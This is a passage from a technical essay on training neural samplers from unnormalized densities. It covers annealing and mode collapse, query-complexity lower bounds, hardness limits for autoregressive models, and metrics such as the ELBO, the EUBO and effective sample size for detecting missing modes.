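Trainers can combine most of these methods with annealing. In the simplest version, they first minimize the reverse KL for a flattened target, such as R(x) raised to the power 0.01. They then increase the exponent slightly and continue training from the current network, repeating this until the exponent reaches 1. The training points are still the model's own samples, but at the start the modes overlap and the model can cover them all. Annealing also uses density evaluations on intermediate targets that nobody wants samples from.

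Sequential tempering, another method in Gabrié's review, uses maximum likelihood at each stage. The trainer runs MCMC on the flattest target, fits the network to the resulting points, and uses the network to propose jumps for the next target. The trainer then refits the network to the samples from that target. This method doesn't require knowing the modes in advance. In a comparison Gabrié reports on a graph-colouring problem, neither kind of training succeeded. Networks trained with the reverse KL produced good solutions with too little variety, while maximum likelihood with tempering gave the right variety but often worse solutions than the target contains.

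*FUND* (Kanaujia and Arora, 2026) mixes the two losses. At each stage, it takes samples from the previous stage's model, weights them by the ratio of the new target to the old model, and fits the network to the weighted samples. It also adds a reverse KL term, whose influence grows gradually within the stage, to sharpen the modes. If the steps between stages are small, the old samples are close enough to the new target to keep the weights moderate. Since each target is a power of R, evaluating the density once at a stored sample gives its score at every later stage.

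Noise can serve the same purpose as a higher temperature. In *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a single bell curve to a target with two narrow modes. With the ordinary reverse KL, the best fit sat on one of the modes. When they added enough noise to both the model and the target, the best fit covered both modes. Their training loss averages over several noise levels. But the noised target has no simple formula, so they estimate its gradient for each training point by running a sampler such as MCMC, and this step uses most of the density evaluations.

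Annealing can also hide a mode. Suppose A is a single outcome with a score of 1, and B consists of a million outcomes with a score of 0.000001 each, so both modes total 1, as before. At power 1/2, A still scores 1, but each outcome in B scores 0.001 and B's total is 1,000. A then holds only 0.1% of the probability, compared with 6% at power 0.8 and about 20% at power 0.9. A sampler that starts at low powers may therefore almost never visit A until the end, when A's probability rises quickly. Gabrié warns that such abrupt changes severely hinder sampling. Some researchers now train the series of intermediate targets along with the network.

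### When training collapses, and how slowly to anneal

Some models collapse because they are too simple. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (2025) studies models that treat all coordinates as independent. It proves that if a target has two components that are far enough apart, the best such model can give arbitrarily little probability to one of them. A more flexible model removes this obstacle but can still collapse during training.

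Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, studied a case in which the target and the model are both mixtures of two round Gaussian clouds, so the model can represent the target exactly. Let R₀ be half the distance between the target's clouds, measured in standard deviations. When they fixed the weights of the model's clouds at the correct values and trained only the positions, training always reached the target if R₀ was below a critical value. Above that value, both of the model's clouds could end up on the same mode, depending on where they started. In moderate dimensions, restarting with a different random seed can therefore help.

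When Soletskyi and colleagues trained the weights as well, one cloud often moved onto a mode while the other's weight shrank towards zero. If the modes were close enough together, the small weight eventually recovered. The recovery time grows like e^(R₀²), so increasing R₀ from 2 to 3 multiplies it by about 150. Someone who stops training before then cannot easily distinguish a slow recovery from a permanent collapse. Normalizing flows behaved similarly. In one two-dimensional test, a flow captured both modes at R₀ = 2.5 but only one at R₀ = 3.1. The researchers conclude that the optimization procedure causes this collapse, since the model was flexible enough to capture both modes.

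*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) extended the analysis to annealing. Its main example has 512 dimensions, R₀ = 3, and modes that hold 80% and 20% of the probability. Ordinary training collapsed. It also collapsed when the model's clouds started out wide enough to cover both modes, even when their width was held fixed. Training succeeded when the temperature (one divided by the exponent on R) started at 90 and fell gradually to 1.

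At temperatures well above R₀², which is 9 here, the reverse KL mainly rewards the model for spreading out, which pushes its two clouds apart. At temperatures well below R₀², each cloud moves to the mode on its side of a boundary. The clouds therefore have to be on different sides before the temperature falls below about R₀². They separate fastest at temperatures only moderately above R₀², so time spent at extreme temperatures is largely wasted.

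Fogliani and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of collapse, which can be written as

P(collapse) = erf( ε · √d · e^(−I) ), with I = √(2/π) · √(1 − κ)/κ · ( √α − R₀/√T₀ ).

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1; d is the number of dimensions; T₀ is the starting temperature; and α is a constant of about 0.85, chosen to fit the experiments. The formula accounts for the imbalance between the modes through ε = log(w/(1 − w)) / (2R₀²), where w is the larger mode's share. The annealing rate κ is log T₀ divided by the annealing time, and the formula assumes κ is below 1.

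In the main example, with a starting temperature of 90, the formula gives a collapse probability of 73% for an annealing time of 10, 17% for a time of 25, and 1% for a time of 50. Starting hotter without allowing more time makes collapse more likely. Raising the starting temperature to 9,000 while keeping the time at 25 increases the probability from 17% to 40%. If the starting temperature is high enough, the probability depends almost entirely on the cooling rate. A trainer who doesn't know how far apart the modes are should therefore increase the annealing time along with the starting temperature, so that the rate never goes up.

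The formula agrees well with simulations of the Gaussian model, and Fogliani and colleagues found the same pattern with normalizing flows, including on a target with five modes. But all these targets are mixtures of Gaussians of equal width, so none has a narrow mode that appears only at the end of annealing. Slow annealing also takes more computation, because every training step draws a new batch of samples and evaluates the density at each one. Halving the annealing rate from a given starting temperature therefore doubles the number of evaluations during annealing.

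## The cost of finding where the probability lies

A trainer without samples has to find the probable candidates by evaluating the density. This can take a few evaluations or more than any computer could ever perform. The number depends on how far the target is from the learner's first guess, and on whether the scores of poor candidates help find better ones.

### Guessing and reweighting

Importance sampling is the simplest way to use a density. A statistician draws n candidates from a proposal q, a distribution that is easy to sample, then evaluates R at each one and gives candidate x the weight R(x)/q(x). The weighted sum of a quantity over the candidates, divided by the sum of the weights, approximates that quantity's average over the target without requiring Z. In Bayesian inference, the prior can be the proposal, and the weight is then the likelihood.

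If the target is spread evenly over a thousandth of the proposal's probability, it takes about a thousand draws to hit it once. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general version of this. The number of draws required is roughly

n ≈ exp( KL(p ‖ q) ),

or 2 to the power of the KL if the KL is in bits. This is the forward KL. They show that with n = exp(KL + t) draws, the average error for a quantity of typical size 1 is at most

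e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P( log [p(x)/q(x)] > KL + t/2 ),

where P is the probability for an x drawn from the target. The term e^(−t/4) shrinks as the number of draws grows. The other term is large if the proposal almost misses some part of the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that substantially fewer than exp(KL) draws are not enough, again provided that log [p(x)/q(x)] stays close to its average, which they say is fairly common in large systems.

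Separated modes can violate this condition. The sampler in the last section that gave one of two equal modes a probability of 0.000001 needs a million draws on average to find that mode, but its forward KL of about 9 bits suggests 500. The log ratio is −1 bit in one mode and 19 bits in the other, so it is far from its average of 9 in both. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis mention only the threshold in their abstract, although their theorems are more precise.

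The rule works better when the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and the proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin. The KL is 53 bits, so the rule gives about 10¹⁶ draws. Statisticians have traditionally chosen n from the variance of the estimate, which here would give about 3 × 10²¹. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the KL averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large weights. The variance can even be infinite when the KL is finite.

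The number of possible outcomes doesn't matter by itself. On a 100 × 100 grid, about 10⁵⁹ paths go from the bottom left corner to the top right using only steps up or right. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider a proposal that flips a coin at every step until the path hits the top or right edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. For estimating averages over all paths, exp(KL) is only about 4, because the proposal is close to the uniform distribution over paths.

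### From 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws to 100,000

When the prior is the proposal, the KL from posterior to prior measures how far the data narrow the prior down. Scientist AI's prior falls exponentially with the length of a theory, so a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down (125 characters of plain text) has a prior probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the data rule out every other theory, the KL is 1,000 bits, and finding the theory by drawing from the prior takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws, or 10³⁰¹.

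Now suppose that 100 intermediate targets each narrow the previous one by 10 bits, and that a network learns each target perfectly before moving to the next. Each stage then needs about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 draws to get one hit, so the whole search needs about 102,400. Getting a hundred hits to learn from at each stage would take about 10 million draws, which is still easy to run if each evaluation takes little compute.

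A combination lock with 100 dials and 1,024 positions on each dial works the same way. If every dial clicks at its correct position, a thief needs at most 102,400 tries. If the lock makes no sound and opens only when all the dials are right, the thief may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. To save this much work, a learner needs intermediate targets whose scores already favour the candidates that lead to the final target.

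The steps also have to be small everywhere, not just on average. If the current target puts almost no probability on part of the next one, the draws will miss that part, as with the two modes above.

The assumption that the network learns each stage perfectly is stronger than it looks. As the last section explained, annealing can hide a narrow mode until the end, and the exp(KL) rule doesn't account for this. Suppose one candidate has a score of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ others have a score of 1, so the first candidate has half of the probability. A trainer anneals by raising the exponent on the scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The KL between neighbouring stages never exceeds about 4 bits, so by the rule each stage should take few draws. But the search still takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws, because the first step should raise the candidate's probability from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁰, and the network can't learn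 this if it has never produced the candidate.

Smaller omissions also compound. If the network loses 5% of the remaining routes to the final target at every stage, only 0.6% are left after 100 stages. Reweighting can correct wrong proportions, but it can't bring back candidates that the network no longer produces.

Finally, the trainer must be able to compute the intermediate scores. This is easy if the stages are powers of R, or if the target is a posterior and each stage adds another batch of data, though then the theories that end up most probable must already do reasonably well on the early batches. Computing the scores can be harder if the stages add noise. *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score* (Koehler and Vuong, 2023) describes a distribution over matrices whose gradient is easy to compute at first. After a certain amount of noise is added, computing the gradient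 becomes as hard as the planted clique problem (finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network), which researchers widely believe to be intractable.

### A limit on every search by evaluation

*On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* (He and Zhang, 2025) proves that no algorithm can do without these conditions in the worst case. In its query model, the target density is proportional to e^(−f(x)), where x is a point in d dimensions and f is the energy. An algorithm chooses a point, receives the values of f and its gradient there, and uses them to choose the next point. It may use randomness, and its computation between queries is unlimited because only the queries count. *Query lower bounds for log-concave sampling* (Chewi, de Dios Pont and colleagues, 2023) notes that this model covers most samplers used in practice. The model also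 covers the training methods of the last section when they start without samples, since they get information about the target only by evaluating R and its gradient.

He and Zhang require two things of the target. Its average squared distance from the origin is at most M, so it can't be spread out too far. And the gradient of f changes by at most L times the distance between two points, so the density has no arbitrarily sharp features. The algorithm's output may differ from the target by ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For d of at least 5 and ε below 1/32, there are always targets for which the algorithm needs at least

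( LM / (dε) )^Ω(d)

queries. The notation Ω(d) stands for an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d. He and Zhang show that it is close to d/2 when LM/(dε) is large.

For a round bell curve, LM/d equals 1. For other targets, its square root is roughly the ratio of the target's overall width to the width of the narrowest feature that L allows. If that ratio is 10 and ε is 0.01, the explicit formula in He and Zhang's theorem gives about 400,000 queries in 10 dimensions and 10⁷⁸ in 100 dimensions. Their proof is loose about constant factors, so the growth with dimension matters more than the exact numbers.

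The proof hides some of the probability in a small ball. He and Zhang start with a bell curve and add a low, flat plateau in a ring far from the centre. The ring has room for an enormous number of small, non-overlapping balls. They pick one and raise the density inside it until the ball holds about 9ε of extra mass. An algorithm that has not queried a point in that ball has received the same answers as it would have if the raised ball were somewhere else. The gradient doesn't help, because the plateau around the ball is flat. The ring's radius is about √(M/ε) and a ball's radius is about √(d/L), apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of balls grows roughly like the ratio of these radii to the power d, which gives the formula above.

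With ε = 0.01, the raised ball holds about 8% of the probability, so about one in twelve samples from this target lies inside it. A dozen samples would usually be enough to locate the ball, which takes around 10⁷⁸ queries to find in 100 dimensions without samples.

He and Zhang also give an algorithm that needs at most (LM/(dε))^O(d) queries, up to a polynomial factor, so their lower bound is tight up to the constant in the exponent. The algorithm divides a large ball into small cubes and evaluates f at the centre of each. It uses these values to estimate Z and the lowest energy, then runs a random walk on a target modified slightly to remove regions of extremely low density. So in the worst case, no method does much better than searching the whole space systematically.

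The bound doesn't apply to log-concave targets, for which f is convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, as it does for a bell curve. Such a target has only one mode, and it can't contain a hidden bump, because raising the density in one distant ball and leaving its surroundings unchanged would break the convexity. The gradient at one point also gives information about distant points, since f can't be lower anywhere on the side towards which it rises. The number of queries therefore grows only polynomially with the dimension and with the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of f. For bell curves with a known centre, Chewi and colleagues give a method that needs about √κ · log d queries, up to a constant factor, or about d if that is smaller. With κ = 100 in 1,000 dimensions, √κ · log d is about 70.

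Sampling can also be much easier than finding the best candidate. He and Zhang show that when LM is proportional to d and ε is fixed, finding the minimum of f takes more queries than sampling, by a factor that grows faster than exponentially in d. A very narrow dip in f can contain the minimum but hold almost no probability, so a sampler doesn't need to find it.

### Starting from samples

Koehler and Vuong studied what happens when a learner has both a gradient and a few samples. They use Langevin dynamics, a random walk that repeatedly takes a small step towards higher density and adds some noise:

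x ← x + h · ∇ log p(x) + √(2h) · noise,

where h is the step size. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of log R, so anyone with an unnormalized density can run this walk. On a target with several modes, it tends to stay in the mode where it starts.

Koehler and Vuong start each walk at a randomly chosen sample from the target and stop it after a limited time. They prove that for a mixture of a fixed number of log-concave components, this produces new samples with approximately the right distribution in time polynomial in the dimension. The walks only have to spread out within modes, not cross between them, because the starting points are already distributed over the modes in about the right proportions. The number of starting samples required depends on the number of components, the weight of the smallest one and the accuracy wanted, but not on the dimension.

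The result holds for an exact gradient as well as a sufficiently accurate learned one, so it shows how much a few samples add to a known density. One example is an equal mixture of two bell curves with the same centre, one with twice the variance of the other. In 100 dimensions, almost all of the narrower curve's probability lies in a thin shell about 10 from the centre, and almost all of the wider one's lies in a thin shell about 14 from it. A walk that starts at the centre soon covers the inner shell, but the time it takes to reach the outer one grows exponentially with the dimension. Koehler and Vuong cite an earlier theorem by Ge and colleagues that algorithms without samples cannot find both components of such a mixture. If the walks start from samples, about half of them start on each shell.

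In a simulation with 32 dimensions, two modes and a gradient learned from samples, 15 starting points were enough for the walks to spread out well within both modes. Rarer modes require more starting points.

Samples show where the probability lies, and a large number of density evaluations may not be able to replace that information. Approximate samples from another source could also eliminate much of the search, which is why researchers use pretrained models as starting points.

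### How hard are real posteriors?

He and Zhang built their targets to be as hard to search as possible, and a real posterior may be much easier. They mention that a polynomial number of queries is enough for some mixtures of bell curves. They also cite an algorithm by Huang and colleagues whose query count grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, provided the target stays smooth while noise gradually turns it into a bell curve.

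The query model also leaves out the density's formula, which most statisticians have. In a linear regression with normally distributed errors and a normal prior, they can use it to calculate the posterior's mean and spread without searching. For other problems, they can often use the formula to design a good proposal, as in the grid path example.

The difficulty of finding the probable theories in a posterior depends on how often a partly correct theory scores better than a wrong one. An astronomer who assumes that planets move in circles can predict their positions approximately and use the remaining errors to work out what to change. But a codebreaker who has all but one bit of a modern encryption key right gets gibberish, just as with a random key. The theories people already know are biased towards those that are easier to find, because somebody found them. For theories in general, 2¹⁰⁰⁰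 draws and 100,000 draws are two extremes, and I know of no theorem that shows where a realistic search falls between them.

### When samples are not enough

Learning from data can also be hard. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguished between a generator, which produces samples from a distribution, and an evaluator, which computes the probability of a given outcome. They proved that if one-way functions exist, some distributions have small, fast generators, but no efficient algorithm can learn those distributions from samples. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

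In one construction, each sample is a random string x followed by f(x), where f is a function with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can produce such pairs quickly. Without the key, f(x) looks random, and a learner who has seen a million pairs still can't work out f(x) for a new x. A model close to the target in forward KL would regularly produce new correct pairs, which would break the function's security. The ability to score pairs wouldn't help much either, because for each x only one of a huge number of possible answers gets a score above zero.

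Generating samples from a distribution and evaluating its probabilities can also differ in difficulty. Kearns and colleagues describe distributions that a simple circuit can generate, although computing the probability of an outcome is as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult logical problem. An efficient algorithm can still learn from samples to generate these distributions. Naor describes the opposite case in the abstract of a talk, *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*: a class of distributions that an algorithm can efficiently learn to evaluate but not to generate.

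*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a more familiar example, in which each document contains a large number followed by its two prime factors. These documents are easy to write because the writer can choose the primes first and multiply them. But a language model that writes from left to right has to produce the number first and then factor it. If factoring is hard, no efficient model of this kind can come close to the right distribution for long numbers, however many documents it trains on. Human writers do something similar when they think of an answer before writing the question, and the text doesn't show the order in which they worked.

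### When no small network can be the sampler

Even a perfect search would not help if the network couldn't represent the target. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one symbol at a time. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs a distribution whose unnormalized density is easy to compute but which no compact autoregressive model can match.

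Each string in their distribution consists of a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make the formula true. To score a string, a program only has to check the values. If they are correct, the score is (1/3) to the power of the string's length plus one, and otherwise it is zero. But after writing the formula, an autoregressive model has to know which first value can still lead to a solution. Computing this probability is as hard as deciding whether a formula has any solution at all, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest in that class.)

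Lin and colleagues assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means that some problem in NP can't be solved by programs whose size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the input, even with a separate program for each length. Under this assumption, either the number of parameters in an autoregressive model or its computation per symbol must grow faster than any polynomial. More training doesn't help, because no suitable parameters exist within polynomial limits on both. Lin and colleagues also prove that a model within those limits can't approximate all the required probabilities to within a constant factor.

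*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) gives a related theorem that is closer to Bayesian inference. The theorem concerns filtering the texts of an efficient autoregressive model to keep only those that meet a condition a program can check quickly. In Bayesian terms, the model is the prior and the check is a likelihood of 0 or 1. If P ≠ NP, then in some cases no efficient autoregressive model produces exactly the texts that remain, let alone with the right probabilities.

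These limits apply to models that must produce the answer directly. Lin and colleagues show that a model can avoid them by first writing hidden intermediate symbols. In their example, it could choose the values first and then write a formula that they satisfy. A model can also avoid the limits by using much more computation on each symbol. However, hidden symbols can make q(x) hard to compute, because many hidden sequences may lead to the same x. Several of the training losses in the last section require q(x).

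### What the refutation of 2026 changed

Theorems about NP-complete problems usually rest on unproved assumptions. One of these, the exponential time hypothesis, stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, grows exponentially with the number of variables n. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026, according to the theory blog *Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). A blog post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n).

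Many arguments that particular problems need exponential time relied on this hypothesis. Those problems may still be hard, but showing it now requires another argument. The practical effect is limited because √log n grows extremely slowly. It only doubles when n goes from a thousand variables to a trillion. The new algorithm is still far slower than any polynomial one.

The theorems in this section about autoregressive models assume P ≠ NP or the stronger statement about P/poly, and the theorem about learning from samples assumes one-way functions, which can exist only if P ≠ NP. None of the theorems depends on the exponential time hypothesis. In December, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P versus NP is still open and that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A November proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version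 of the question, doesn't settle it, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Fortnow also points out that programs and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

He and Zhang's lower bound needs no such assumption, because it counts queries rather than computing time. A practical algorithm that proved P = NP might let a program that reads the formula for R avoid the search, but a program that only evaluates R and its gradient would still have to find the hidden ball.

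## How one can tell that training has succeeded

Developers set some text aside before training a language model, then average −log q(x) over it afterwards. These texts are fresh samples from the target, so the average is an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy, which is the forward KL plus the target's entropy. That entropy is unknown, but it is the same for every model and cancels when developers compare two of them. If one model's held-out loss is 0.1 nats per text lower than another's (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), its estimated forward KL is also 0.1 nats lower. If the difference varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1 nat, 10,000 texts are enough to measure the average difference to within about 0.01 nats. Researchers can therefore rank models, plot loss against compute and fit scaling laws without knowing how far any model is from perfect.

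Held-out text also tests coverage. If a mode holds a thousandth of the target's probability, about ten of the 10,000 texts should come from it. If a model gives that mode a millionth of its proper probability, its loss on each of those texts will be about 13.8 nats higher than that of a model that has learned the mode.

Measuring a model by its log-likelihood on held-out texts only works if those texts don't also appear in the training data, and if q(x), the probability the model assigns to a text x, can be computed. Diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually removing noise or filling in gaps, usually provide only a lower bound on log q(x). *Generative Frontiers* (2026) points out that the gap between this bound and the true value differs from model to model, which makes their scores hard to compare. Samples from the target are therefore not quite sufficient, but for ordinary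 language models the measurement is simple and takes little compute.

### Two bounds on log Z

A trainer with an unnormalized density can compute the weight w(x) = R(x)/q(x) of any point, if q(x) is computable. Because R(x) = Z · p(x), the logarithm of the weight is log Z + log [p(x)/q(x)]. Averaging it over samples from the model gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and averaging it over samples from the target gives the evidence upper bound, or EUBO:

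ELBO = log Z − KL(q ‖ p)

EUBO = log Z + KL(p ‖ q).

Statisticians call Z the "evidence" in Bayesian inference. If the four outcomes have scores 8, 4, 2 and 2 and a model gives each a probability of 1/4, the weights are 32, 16, 8 and 8. In bits, the ELBO is 3.75, log Z is 4 and the EUBO is 4.25.

The EUBO equals the held-out loss, which is the average of −log q(x) over target samples, plus the average of log R(x) over the same samples. The second average doesn't depend on the model, so two models' EUBOs differ by exactly as much as their held-out losses. But computing the EUBO requires samples from the target, which someone training a sampler doesn't have.

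The ELBO needs no samples from the target, and it can rank models even when log Z is unknown, because log Z is the same for all of them. However, it ranks them by reverse KL. An example is again the sampler that has learned one of two equal modes and gives the other a probability of 0.000001. Its weights are about 1 in the learned mode and about a million in the other. With natural logarithms, the true log Z is 0.69 and the EUBO is about 6.9, but without target samples the trainer sees only the ELBO, which is about 0.

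A sampler that reproduces a fraction s of the target perfectly and omits the rest has an ELBO only log(1/s) below log Z, so omitting 90% of the target lowers the ELBO by 2.3 nats. The ELBO falls further, by 3.8 nats, for a sampler that covers all of a 100-dimensional Gaussian but makes every coordinate 20% too wide.

### When collapse improves the score

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports results for twelve sampling methods. One of its targets, an equal mixture of 40 round bell curves in 50 dimensions with log Z = 0, shows that a sampler can miss most modes and still have a relatively high ELBO. The simplest method, which fits a single bell curve with independent coordinates, had an ELBO of −3.69, the second-best of the twelve. That equals log(1/40), the value expected from a model that matches one mode and omits the other 39. Two diffusion-based samplers that resisted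 mode collapse, LDVI and MCD, had ELBOs of −29 and −185.

The EUBO reversed this order, with 164 for the single bell curve, 51 for LDVI and 44 for MCD. The EUBO is also an imperfect measure of collapse. A third diffusion-based sampler, PIS, had an EUBO of 3,626, even though Blessing and colleagues found that the diffusion-based methods kept their modes on this target. For such samplers q(x) is usually intractable, so researchers compute the bounds over whole paths from noise to sample. This loosens the bounds by an amount that depends on the method.

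Tuning can also cause collapse. In the same study, starting a sampler from a narrow initial distribution gave a tight ELBO but could limit the sampler to a few modes. Learning the initial distribution often caused collapse while raising the ELBO. Choosing settings by ELBO may therefore select for collapse. On the seven targets based on real data, Blessing and colleagues had neither log Z nor target samples, so they could report only the ELBO.

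Later work has the same difficulty. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) notes that the EUBO and two common distances between sets of samples all require unbiased samples from the target. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) found the ELBO unreliable even for comparing samplers of molecular shapes, which it connects with averaging the logarithms of the weights. One sample with a weight of e^(−10,000) lowers that average over a thousand samples by about 10 nats, though it contributes almost nothing to any reweighted result.

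### What a small training loss guarantees

Trajectory balance has a loss of zero when the sampler is perfect, so its floor, unlike that of a language model's loss, is known. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved what a small average loss L implies:

KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) ≤ c · √(C · L).

Here c is at most 2, and C measures how badly the training points cover the places where model and target disagree. When the sampler in the two-mode example is trained on its own output, L is about 0.0002, c is 1 and C is about 500,000. The bound is then about 10 nats, and the true sum is 6.9. A trainer who hasn't found the second mode might assume that C is close to 1 and conclude that the error is at most 0.014. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the distribution that C depends on in practice.

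Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, derived a certificate that avoids C. The trainer draws m samples from the target and n from the model, and checks that the loss is at most c² at every one. (This c is a tolerance chosen by the trainer.) With confidence 1 − 2α, the total variation distance is then at most

e^(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n.

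With a thousand samples from each side, c = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.11, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. In the two-mode example, ten target samples would have a 99.9% chance of revealing the failure, because half of target samples have a loss of 191. But this certificate also requires target samples.

A large loss can be just as misleading. Lei and colleagues consider a sampler that is correct except on one of many equally likely outcomes. If there are a million outcomes and the sampler gives this one a millionth of its correct probability, the loss at that outcome is 191, but the total variation distance is about one in a million.

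Some popular measures don't test whether a sampler produces outcomes in the right proportions. Researchers often judge GFlowNets by how many high-scoring objects they find, or by an "accuracy" equal to the samples' average score divided by the target's, capped at 100%. For the four outcomes, the target's average score is 5.5, so a sampler that produces only A, which scores 8, has an accuracy of 100%. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) found that two GFlowNet variants trained without a constraint that correct sampling requires had an accuracy of 100% on every task where they were tested, while a GFlowNet that closely matched the target had between 81% and 97%.

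da Silva and colleagues propose comparing q and R on small random sets of objects instead. Within each set they rescale both to add up to one, so Z cancels. On two tasks small enough to check, the average discrepancy had a rank correlation of 0.99 and 0.90 with the total variation distance. A set that contains points from both modes of the two-mode target would expose the collapsed sampler immediately. But somebody has to put a point from the missing mode into the set.

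### Effective sample size and estimates of Z

The effective sample size, or ESS, measures how evenly the weights are spread. For n samples from the model, as a fraction of n, it is

ESS = (Σ w)² / (n · Σ w²).

The normalized effective sample size (ESS) of n samples is 1 if all their importance weights are equal and close to 1/n if one weight dominates. The collapsed two-mode sampler almost always draws all thousand samples in a batch from the known mode, which gives an ESS of 1.00. About one batch in a thousand includes a point from the other mode, and the ESS then drops to 0.001. Blessing and colleagues observed this all-or-nothing pattern on multimodal targets.

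Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, built a sampler that had an ESS of 0.99 but missed 87% of the target. Networks trained with the reverse KL also had a high ESS, between 0.91 and 0.97, when they reached only two of eight modes. The ESS does fall when a sampler reaches every mode but in the wrong proportions, because the weights then differ between modes.

A trainer can look for missing modes by comparing two estimates of Z, one from the sampler's average weight and one from a long annealed MCMC run. If the sampler omits part of the target, its average weight estimates only the Z of the part it covers. In the two-mode example, a typical batch gives 1 instead of 2. If the MCMC run gives 2, the sampler is missing half of the target. But this comparison can't detect wrong proportions. When a sampler reaches every mode, its average weight has an expected value of Z no matter how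 it divides its samples among them. In Xu's tests, the comparison showed no missing modes while up to 64% of the probability was in the wrong modes.

The annealed run can miss the same modes as the sampler, and if its estimate of Z is too low, the trainer may wrongly conclude that training has succeeded. In Xu's experiments, the best annealed runs took between 70% and 280% as much computation as training the sampler, and on the hardest target the estimate of the missing fraction was still off by 0.11 on average.

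### Searching for what is missing

Xu's alternative relies on the fact that finding one point in a missing mode takes less work than learning to sample the mode. The check climbs from many scattered starting points to peaks of R. It estimates each mode's share of the probability from the height and curvature of its peak, assigns the sampler's outputs to their nearest peaks, and compares the two sets of shares. On three synthetic 16-dimensional targets, this took 2.7% as much computation as training, and the estimated missing fraction was off by 0.001 to 0.02 on average. The check detects both missing modes and modes sampled in the wrong proportions, and it doesn't require q(x).

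The check takes longer as the dimension rises, and Xu estimates that at about 700 dimensions it would take as long as training. It also requires curvature, so it can't handle discrete objects such as theories written in symbols. On a cluster of 13 atoms with roughly 1,500 stable arrangements, 500 searches found arrangements that held only 3% to 4% of the estimated probability at higher temperatures, and the arrangements with the most probability were not the easiest to find.

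Running more searches to check for new modes is sensible, but a thousand searches have a 90% chance of missing a mode that only one search in 10,000 reaches. Xu proves, with an argument similar to He and Zhang's hidden ball, that no finite number of finite-precision evaluations can rule out another mode that holds nearly all the probability. According to *Tensor Train Diffusion* (2026), no existing sampling algorithm is guaranteed to find all modes.

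### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test a training method on synthetic targets from which they can draw exact samples. Blessing and colleagues tested methods on mixtures and found that all but the simplest reached every mode in two dimensions, while only the diffusion-based ones avoided mode collapse in 50 and 200 dimensions. Such tests allow a fair comparison of methods, but they are weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a new posterior, because researchers choose targets that are easy to sample by other means and can use the known answer to tune the method.

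Simulation-based calibration tests a sampler on the statistician's own model. The statistician draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates data from it, and has the sampler produce, say, 99 hypotheses for those data. The statistician then ranks all 100 hypotheses by some numerical feature, and repeats the procedure many times. The original hypothesis is an exact sample from the posterior given the simulated data, so if the sampler is correct, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. A sampler that always omits a mode containing half the posterior probability would fail, because the original would lie in that mode half the time.

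A sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior will still pass the test, unless the feature used for ranking also depends on the data. The test also averages over simulated datasets, which may all be unlike the real one. This could be a severe limitation for Scientist AI, because short theories drawn at random would rarely generate data that look anything like observations of our world.

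### Compute to reach a given quality

Developers of a language model can use a fitted curve to estimate how much compute they need to reach a given held-out loss. If the model missed a substantial part of the target distribution, its held-out loss would be noticeably higher.

Someone training a sampler can plot a similar curve of the ELBO against compute. For the collapsed two-mode sampler, the curve levels off at 0 even though half the target is missing, and extrapolating it gives an estimated log Z of 0 instead of 0.69. If the sampler later starts to cover the other mode, the ELBO can rise by 0.69, but one can't predict from the earlier curve whether this will happen or how much compute it will take.

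The compute needed to reach a given ELBO is well defined and measurable. The compute needed to cover the target to a given accuracy is also well defined, but researchers can measure it only where they have target samples or another reliable way to find all the important modes. Elsewhere, they can report how much compute they used to search for missing modes and how many they found.

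## Experiments that compare the two on the same target

Researchers can compare training from samples with training from a density only on targets for which they have both. These include Gaussian mixtures, which they can sample exactly, and small physical systems, for which a long MCMC run can produce reference samples.

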